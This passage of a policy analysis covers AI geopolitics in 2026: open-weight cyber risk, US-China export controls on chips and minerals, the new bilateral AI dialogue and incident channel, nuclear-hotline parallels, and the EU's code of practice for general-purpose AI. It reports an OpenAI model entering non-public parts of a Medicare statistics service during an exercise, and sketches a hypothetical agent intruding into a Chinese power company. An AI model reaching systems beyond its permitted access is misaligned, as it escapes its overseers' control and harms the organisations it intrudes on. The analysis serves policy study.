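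The record since GLM-5.3's release supports neither side fully. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls arguing that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert still largely holds his view but says he is nervous about it. More disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws first, and it is unclear how many of the hacks, if any, used open-weight models.

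According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have reduced legal use in the United States, but attackers abroad would have kept the copies they had already downloaded.

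## Export controls on chips, minerals and AI technology

Governments can restrict physical goods such as chips and gallium far more effectively than published model weights, which anyone can download. The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and China has responded by restricting exports of minerals used in chips, motors and weapons. Both went further in autumn 2026, when China proposed controls on AI technology itself and the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres.

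### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term *weaponized interdependence* in 2019. They observed that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, because a hub becomes cheaper or more useful as more people rely on it. A government with authority over a hub can cut an opponent off from it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*, or watch what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian service that banks use to exchange payment messages. The United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist money after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

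A government with an important company on its territory has this power only if its laws let it give the company orders, an agency can enforce them, and the target has no good substitute for what the company makes. Laws can also extend a government's power to companies outside its territory. The United States, for example, claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so it can restrict chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

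A supplier can usually do more harm by stopping deliveries than by raising prices. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains this through an input's share of the finished product's cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would add only 0.9% to that cost, but without gallium the manufacturer could not make the chip.

### Where the chokepoints are

Akimitsu compares concentration across the stages of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu's figure for high-bandwidth memory is 4,174, which three suppliers with shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would produce (57² + 22² + 21²). Dividing 10,000 by 4,174 gives 2.4, the number of equal-sized suppliers that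 would give the same concentration.

| Stage | Main supplier | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | About a dozen developers | 19% for the largest | 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies | 63% together | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Three companies | 74% together | 2,030 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 86% | Not calculated |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% for the largest | 4,174 |
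| Packaging of processors with memory | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | 92% | Not calculated |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |

Concentration is low among the models people use and very high in the materials and machines behind them. The scores slightly understate concentration because they leave out small suppliers that a source does not list separately. For example, if one rival held the other 10% of packaging, the packaging score would be 8,200.

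The index also depends on whether it counts companies or countries. For minerals, Akimitsu counts countries, which makes sense for export controls because the Chinese government can stop exports from all of its refiners at once. If memory were counted the same way, South Korea would have nearly 80% of the market and the score would be about 6,600. Frontier model developers score around 500 when counted by company but over 5,000 when counted by country, because almost all of them are American or Chinese.

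*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) measures concentration using business relationships that a language model extracted from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. A ranking method that places suppliers above their customers puts TSMC furthest upstream. The 740 companies in computing and hardware are as concentrated as 18 equal companies would be, compared with 28 for models and 38 for data.

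Both studies therefore find hardware more concentrated than models. But Cen and colleagues count reported ties, which are a weak guide to market share, and they began their search with 36 model developers. ASML is not among the six organisations they list as furthest upstream, even though TSMC depends on its machines. This method can miss the tightest chokepoints because a monopolist with few customers appears in few news stories.

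### From chip controls to a truce

The American rules of October 2022 required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the United States restricted those too. It extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing worldwide and covered some model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term tightening that has come "in fits and starts".

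Export controls have affected China's computing power more visibly than its models. China has far less computing power than the United States, yet its best models are only months behind. The United States would probably have led in computing power without the controls, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the gap. The controls have not ended Chinese demand for American chips. At the end of 2025, ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the US government allowed the sales.

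China began its mineral export controls with gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It required export licences for them in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply, according to Akimitsu, and companies in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States announced projects to recover the metal.

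The rare-earth controls of 2025 did damage much faster. In April, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China required licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Chinese customs figures show that magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week. In October China announced licences for five more rare earths and for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It would have decided case by case on sales for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. The announcement came ten days after the United States extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. Trump then threatened an additional tariff of 100%.

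The two countries had agreed in May 2025 to lower their tariffs for 90 days, and had extended that truce once. On 30 October, Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed on a broader one-year truce. China suspended the October controls and its ban on gallium sales to the United States, while the United States suspended the subsidiary rule and cut some tariffs. China's licensing requirements from April 2025 stayed in force, so it could still slow deliveries.

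The latest extension runs only until 10 January 2027, two months past the original one-year term. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders' 2026 meetings also produced a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs.

### New restrictions during the truce

Both governments kept adding smaller measures. In June 2026 the United States added more Chinese companies to its list of alleged military companies. China responded by restricting exports to ten American organisations and taking government procurement measures against 46 American companies, according to its commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026).

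Another round of trade restrictions followed in August. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that tracks trade controls, reports that the United States had in principle banned imports and sales of several foreign-made products, including drones and advanced robots, and had barred imports from 43 more Chinese companies over forced labour. China responded by tightening controls on drone-related exports to the United States, sanctioning seven American companies and opening a security investigation into imported printers and copiers. In a statement carried by Webull (2026), China's commerce ministry called its countermeasures "generally restrained" but promised more if the United States continued.

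On 16 October China published its draft controls on AI technology. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that China could restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. It would also restrict some designs for AI chips and memory.

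The draft has wide exemptions and does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. China mainly wants oversight when a company transfers the technology or runs it on servers abroad. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, so the first visible effect was an extra procedure rather than a halt to open releases.

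The draft gives China some leverage over foreign users of its models, but less than it has over mineral buyers, because the users would lose only future models. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, more than twice their highest weekly share in 2025. The size limit is a poor measure of danger. Kimi K3 exceeds it, but GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking skills, falls below it with 320 billion parameters. The draft would therefore restrict a model like GLM-5.3 only on grounds of capability.

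The United States then acted against chip rental. Chinese companies that could not import restricted chips could still use them remotely in other countries. BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, said its new rule was meant to stop such arrangements from circumventing the existing restrictions. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of these chips, a tiny fraction of the world's total.

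Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips might reach China from there. There are exceptions for American-owned buyers. Operators now have to find out where their customers' parent companies are based and how much computing power they use. The US government can obtain this information through licence applications, so the rule has a panopticon effect as well as a chokepoint effect.

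Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. According to Ng, the meeting was warm but left the chip dispute unresolved. It is too early to measure how much computing power Chinese companies have lost.

### Whether mutual dependence restrains the two powers

The events of October 2025 fit the view that mutual dependence produced the truce. Each government announced a measure that could have seriously disrupted the other's industry, and within weeks both had suspended their measures. The United States gave up an export control, at least temporarily, to restore rare earth shipments. In 2026 each government retaliated mostly against named companies or particular products, and China did not bring back the October controls even after the chip-rental rule.

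Other motives could explain the truce. Tariffs hurt both economies, and Trump wanted China to buy more American farm goods. An analyst quoted by Ng says such a deal would be relatively easy to reach and could help Trump politically after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Nobody can clearly separate these motives from fear of a cut-off, because there have been only a few rounds of escalation to study.

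The restraint also has limits, since the United States tightened its chip controls despite the truce. A shortage of magnets can close a car factory within weeks, while a shortage of computing power slows a rival over months or years, without a sudden crisis to respond to. Mutual dependence seems to deter measures that cause immediate damage better than measures that gradually weaken a competitor, and AI controls mostly work gradually.

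### Whether each use speeds up the escape

A less hopeful reading is that every cut-off leads the target to look for another supplier, so the restraint gradually weakens. The gallium projects announced since 2023 support this reading. Akimitsu also finds that most mineral chokepoints came from investment in processing rather than geology. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt, and other countries could build refineries too.

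So far these efforts have hardly reduced the dependence. The concentration index for gallium production rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025, despite two years of Chinese controls. For rare-earth mining it rose from 3,768 to 5,054, while for tungsten it fell from 7,134 to 6,242. Dependence could still fall later, since a new mine typically takes a decade or more to go from discovery to production. Japan has had longer to adapt, because China interrupted its rare-earth supplies during a dispute in 2010. At the time, Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China, and the share has since fallen to around 60%.

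Importers will probably find alternatives to some export-controlled materials sooner than others. Existing plants that process aluminium and zinc ores could supply five times as much gallium as the world now produces if they added equipment to recover it. Rare earths are harder to replace because magnets made without them are about a tenth as strong, and recyclers collect less than 5% of used magnets.

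New suppliers also have to stay in business when China isn't restricting exports. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal became available. A truce that brings back cheap Chinese supplies can therefore ruin the companies that would have reduced dependence on China, unless governments guarantee them a price or buy their output. For this reason, China may preserve its chokepoints better by allowing exports than by restricting them.

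Chinese developers could get around the chip controls more easily by renting chips than by replacing them, but the November rule makes renting harder. They now have a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. ASML's monopoly in lithography is a more lasting obstacle to getting around the controls.

The evidence therefore suggests that these chokepoints will encourage restraint for the next few years but erode over a longer period. Their uneven erosion could cause trouble, because a government that expects its chokepoint to disappear before its rival's has a reason to use it while it still can. The model of linked agreements also suggests that each side's promises become less believable as it needs the other less.

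### Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan

Four other governments have important chokepoints on their territory but little freedom to use them. Taiwan's is the largest, but American law mostly determines which Chinese customers TSMC may serve, so TSMC in effect screens customers for the US government. The November rule adds to this screening. When certain unapproved designers order an advanced chip, foundries and packaging companies must presume it is a restricted AI chip, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

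The Netherlands has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and has never licensed their sale to China. In 2023, under American pressure, it also began to require licences for some older types of machine. China was still able to put pressure on the Netherlands by restricting simple chips. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of such chips. China retaliated by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China, carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch government suspended the takeover order in November.

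South Korea is exposed to pressure from both the United States and China. Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to send advanced memory chips to China and to equip their large factories there. China could also hurt the companies through those factories, so South Korea would suffer if its government used the country's lead in memory against either side.

Japan makes many of the materials and machines that chip factories need, but this has not deterred China from restricting exports to it. China tightened controls on goods with military uses in January 2026. CISTEC records that in February and June China banned such exports to a total of 40 Japanese organisations and put another 40 on a watch list. Suppliers to those on the watch list must submit pledges and undergo strict checks on how the buyer will use the goods. The truce between Washington and Beijing did not protect Japan. A chokepoint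 may deter little unless the other side believes that its owner would use it despite the harm to itself.

These governments can still influence American policy by objecting to it. According to Morrison Foerster, both allies and industry protested before the United States decided to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule. The four governments have used their influence mainly to keep trade open, and none has made its supplies conditional on how an American or Chinese developer tests its models.

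### Whether any control produced a safety standard

None of the controls described here appears to have led another country to adopt a safety standard. The BIS announcement of the chip-rental rule mentions national security and circumvention, but no tests or safeguards for the models that customers train. China used its rare-earth controls in a dispute over tariffs and trade blacklists. It justified its measures against Japan as a response to "re-militarization" (Sinocism's translation).

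China's draft of October 2026 comes closest in its stated aims. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and ensure "that AI remains under human control". But the reported criteria concern a model's size, capabilities, training data and intended use, so a very large model could need export permission even after careful testing, and a smaller one could be exported without any testing.

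The nearest American attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required foreign data centres that wanted large numbers of chips to meet security requirements, partly to prevent the theft of model weights. This would have set a standard for security but not for how safely the models behave. The November rule formally repealed most of it, including the control on weights, a month after China proposed restricting exports of its own largest models.

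In June 2026 the US Commerce Department also asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. It later lifted the restrictions. Limiting who can use a dangerous model offers some protection, but nationality is a crude measure of risk, and these restrictions placed no requirements on foreign developers.

The American and Chinese governments have used their leverage to get each other's trade restrictions lifted. They discussed AI risks at the same summits, but apparently without offering chips or minerals in exchange for safety commitments. The United States could use its new licences for such an exchange. For example, it could require customers with a licence to rent more than 760 H100s to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and withdraw the licence if they did not comply. Chinese companies might see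 this as another attempt to hold them back, and they would have reason to accept only while American chips remained clearly better than Huawei's.

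## The US–China dialogue and incident channel of 2026

As a result of the 2026 summits, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks and to open an *incident channel*, through which each can warn the other when something goes seriously wrong with one of its models. Neither government has published rules for the channel, and it is unclear whether the talks due in November took place.

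### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to value the talks as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, but the United States wanted a specialised forum for managing risks.

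*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the Geneva talks as modest. The main result came in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue under the next American president, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes mainly to who had staffed them.

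When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected something fairly narrow, a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful AI models away from criminals and other non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also thought China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI.

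The first session took place in the United States in September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the eighth round of trade talks and that China's commerce ministry described it as a dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, had predicted only an attempt to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. The American side went further and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and both governments announced the dialogue and the channel within two days.

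### Two versions of one agreement

*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American text, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) contains an English version of the Chinese text.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
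| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two governments' wording is so similar that officials probably negotiated it together, except that they use different terms for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept "AI" throughout. The difference is mostly unimportant for now, but it could become a loophole because superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability. A government that wanted to hide an accident with an ordinary model could argue that the model was not superintelligent.

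The Chinese text adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The two countries might therefore handle accidents with military AI through a different channel from accidents with commercial models, though nobody has confirmed this.

Neither version of the AI agreement mentions testing, safeguards or verification. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed none of these American expectations.

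### What happened in November

By 17 November, according to EconoTimes, the governments had still not announced a date for the next exchange. The Korea Times had suggested that it might be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which took place on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of that meeting, mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Trump and Xi did discuss AI, so either government could count the meeting as the exchange. But a conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for specialists comparing test methods. If specialists met separately, no result has become widely known.

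BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a larger achievement, but there are good reasons to doubt it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and did not explain what the guardrails were. In Xinhua's account, Xi only proposed that the two countries coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and make sure AI stays under human control. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

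The report may refer to a pledge on military AI that Bessent announced the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. One is that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that no *major* military operation should begin without a human. Using a drone that selects its own targets in a battle ordered by a general would break the first version of the pledge but perhaps not the second.

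Xi's remark about human control fits either version, but Xinhua reported no military pledge, so the evidence for one is the word of a senior American official who had travelled with Trump. Such a pledge, if China confirmed it, would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other uses of force. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, since a weapon looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target.

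The two leaders also disagreed about rules. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation and human control. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xi's position sounds more cooperative, but Xinhua's account includes no limit that China would accept. An incident channel can survive this disagreement because two governments can warn each other of accidents without sharing any safety rules.

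### How an incident channel works

Governments setting up an incident channel have to agree in advance what counts as an incident, who reports it, to whom, how soon, and what happens next, so that officials don't have to work these things out during an emergency. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the fullest American description of the channel, in which either nation can promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

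| Question | What officials have said | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| What counts? | "Serious" incidents; the American proposal covered national security threats | The threshold, and whether it includes near misses and misuse by criminals |
| Who reports? | The government whose country's model is involved | How that government learns of the incident from a company |
| To whom? | The other government | Which office, and who works there at night |
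| How soon? | "Promptly" | Hours or days |
| What follows? | Nothing public | Whether the other side must reply, share evidence or delay retaliation |

In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the threshold for sending alerts and their content were unclear. Neither was any clearer by mid-November.

The threshold is probably the hardest to agree on. Officials will stop reading alerts carefully if it is so low that they receive too many, but if it is too high, a small intrusion may go unreported and the other side may mistake it for the start of an attack. A threshold based on damage would also delay warnings, which are most useful before anyone knows how much damage there will be. One alternative is to report any loss of control in which a model reaches computers in the other country, whatever it does there.

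### A hypothetical incident

In June 2026, a model in an internal OpenAI exercise entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Suppose a similar accident involved an unreleased American agent and a power company in southern China.

1. After two hours, the power company notices an intruder that is using an American cloud provider's addresses. Chinese officials cannot tell whether it is a criminal, an American spy agency or a failed test.
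2. After five hours, the laboratory notices, stops the agent and saves its logs. The New York and California laws would give it days to report, and only to state officials, who don't run the channel. An intrusion that injured nobody might not even meet California's definition of a critical safety incident.
3. Once federal officials hear of the accident, they decide whether it is serious enough for an alert. They may hesitate, because an alert would reveal that an unreleased American model can break into power companies.
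4. They send China the time of the intrusion, the addresses involved, a description of what the agent did, and instructions for finding any copies it left behind.
5. Chinese officials confirm that they have received the message, compare it with the power company's records and pass on the instructions. They then decide whether they believe that it was an accident.

Sending the message takes minutes, but the second and third steps could take days. A fast channel between governments therefore needs an equally fast one between each government and its developers.

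An alert cannot prove that the intrusion was an accident, but it can change how likely a deliberate attack seems. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. They think that the United States would report 90% of real accidents and would disguise 30% of deliberate attacks by sending a false alert. After an alert, the chance of a deliberate attack is

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08

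If no alert comes, the same reasoning raises it to 64%. The numbers are invented, but varying them shows what the channel's value depends on.

| Accidents the sender reports | Attacks it disguises as accidents | Chance of an attack after an alert | Chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 8% | 64% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% | 26% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the receiver thinks the sender would be just as likely to send an alert after an attack as after an accident, so the receiver can't use the alert to distinguish the two. In the first row, the channel is reliable enough that silence looks suspicious, so a laboratory that reports an accident too late could make its own government look guilty.

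The channel also works differently for closed and open-weight models. Suppose criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital. The hospital would find out before the Chinese developer, so China would have nothing to report. China could help mainly by explaining how the model behaves or by catching any attackers on its own territory. It is also unclear whether such a case would involve China's "own" model in Bessent's sense.

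Developers of closed models can detect many more of the accidents their models cause than developers of open models can, so the United States might send more alerts than it receives, even if Chinese models caused just as much harm. American officials could easily mistake this imbalance for Chinese dishonesty unless the two sides discuss it beforehand.

### The nuclear hotline

Berkowitz notes that some people compare the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The original hotline between Washington and Moscow was actually a pair of teleprinters, because written messages are easier to translate and harder to misunderstand. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one important message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

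The 1963 hotline let the United States and the Soviet Union exchange messages quickly, but it did not oblige them to do so. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The government whose weapon it was also had to try to make it harmless. In 1987 they agreed to open risk reduction centres, staffed around the clock. The AI agreement of September 2026 resembles the 1963 hotline without the duties added in 1971. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical failure could therefore be mistaken for an attack.

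AI incidents are harder for such a system to handle than nuclear accidents. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and would normally have been the first to hear of an accident, whereas private companies run most frontier models. It is also much easier to recognise a nuclear explosion than to work out who or what is behind a computer intrusion.

The United States and China have a poor record with hotlines. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has tended to withdraw contact when relations are bad, which is when American officials most want it. Regular use can help. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have sent each other test messages every hour, so a message through it is not in itself a political gesture. The AI channel could carry a daily test and monthly reports of minor incidents.

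### When safety methods reveal capabilities

The dialogue is meant to cover safety methods as well as accidents, but nuclear history suggests that complex methods may be hard to share. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when the United States has helped rivals protect their nuclear weapons from accidents and unauthorised use. He argues that a state can pass on simple safety technologies through general conversation, but that complex ones require scientists from both sides to work together closely, which takes trust and may expose secrets.

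Coded locks for nuclear weapons illustrate the problem. In the early 1960s, American officials described the idea in public, partly because they wanted the Soviet Union to control its own weapons better. They did not need to hand over a design. But more advanced locks are built deep into the warhead, so explaining one properly can reveal how the warhead works. When Chinese scientists asked about such locks in the 1990s, the US government reportedly refused for this reason. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did cooperate on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, but that work stopped after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American weapon designs.

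AI safety methods also vary in how much they reveal when shared. Recommending that developers test for hacking ability before release, or sharing a standard form for reporting accidents, reveals almost nothing. Detailed tests and their results are more sensitive. Questions that measure whether a model can help make a biological weapon may themselves contain dangerous information, and a full set of scores would show a rival where American models are strongest.

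Tests of hacking ability carry a further risk because they often consist of simulated networks with automatic scoring, which a developer can also use to train a model to attack. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in a similar way, so an American test of this kind could be as useful to a Chinese developer for training as for safety. Both governments therefore have a reason to begin with general methods and keep the test material to themselves. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details.

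### The case against the talks, and a reply

Semafor describes an American debate about the talks that does not follow party lines. Even some supporters of a channel distrust China, and some opponents think a dialogue could backfire. Bessent, who led the September talks, does not sound trusting either. Less than two weeks before them, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

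Sceptics also point out that neither government can verify what the other reports. That would defeat an agreement to slow down, but it matters much less for a promise to give warnings, because a government's developers don't gain a lead when it keeps quiet about an accident. The receiver can also check part of each alert against its own computer records. The promise is weakest for accidents involving secret models, which a government has the most reason to hide even though the other side most needs to know about them.

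Either side could also use the talks to gain an advantage. China might demand better access to chips in return for taking part, and Brookings lists both the chip controls and China's access to American models among the issues the two sides need to address. So far there is no sign that the United States has made such a concession, since it tightened its controls on chip rental in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. A subtler danger is that leaders could cite the dialogue as proof that they are dealing with the risks, and so feel less pressure to do anything more demanding.

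The AI talks are part of the trade talks, so they could stop if the two sides do not extend the trade truce again in January. But the arrangement has an advantage over the Geneva talks, because the trade negotiators meet often and report to officials close to both leaders. Once the channel has its own staff, the governments would be wise to separate it from the trade talks.

The best argument for modest channels is that nobody can build one quickly in the middle of a crisis. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, and finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Chinese analyst Wang Zichen says that working-level contacts and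 crisis mechanisms could make stability less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship. That requires permanent staff, which the Geneva talks lacked and neither government has yet announced for the new channel.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could name an office on each side, agree on a provisional definition of an incident and set a time limit for alerts without easing chip controls or slowing any developer.

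## Rules from Europe, middle powers and international bodies

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but neither has accepted a safety rule that limits its developers. Governments with few or no frontier developers have tried to write such rules. The European Union has the most leverage because most developers want to sell to its customers. Other governments have relied on testing expertise, joint declarations and the United Nations. They have had some success with rules on testing and reporting, but almost none with rules that would slow developers.

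### What Europe requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default means any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, report serious incidents and reduce serious risks. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

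In July 2025, independent experts finished a voluntary code that fills in the details. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer writes a safety framework and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each new model when it goes on sale. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. A developer has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

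Under the code, each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable and can release a model without the AI Office's permission. A company could therefore keep a competitor clause in its framework, but it would have to tell the AI Office why it made any change under that clause.

The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for risk to particular people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The White House Accord's four layers divide the work in much the same way. This could reflect European influence, or the Accord's drafters could have taken the idea from other safety-critical industries, which have used similar divisions for years.

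Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The list of signatories includes no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the code for "overreach", TechInformed reports. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" in a statement reproduced by Mondaq.

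A company that refuses to sign the EU code of practice must still comply with the law and show its compliance some other way. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### How a large market carries rules abroad

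The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for the way EU rules can spread without a treaty. A company must follow EU rules to sell in Europe, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two versions of its business. Chemical makers and websites have often done this.

Suppose a developer earns 100 a year in Europe. Following a rule would cost it C in Europe and another L in the rest of the world. Following the rule only in Europe would avoid L but add D, the cost of treating Europe separately. The developer follows the rule everywhere if L is less than D and C + L is less than the 100 it would lose by leaving Europe.

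| Rule | C | L | D | Left of the 100 if it complies everywhere | Left if it complies only in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | 10 | 2 | 30 | 88 | 60 |
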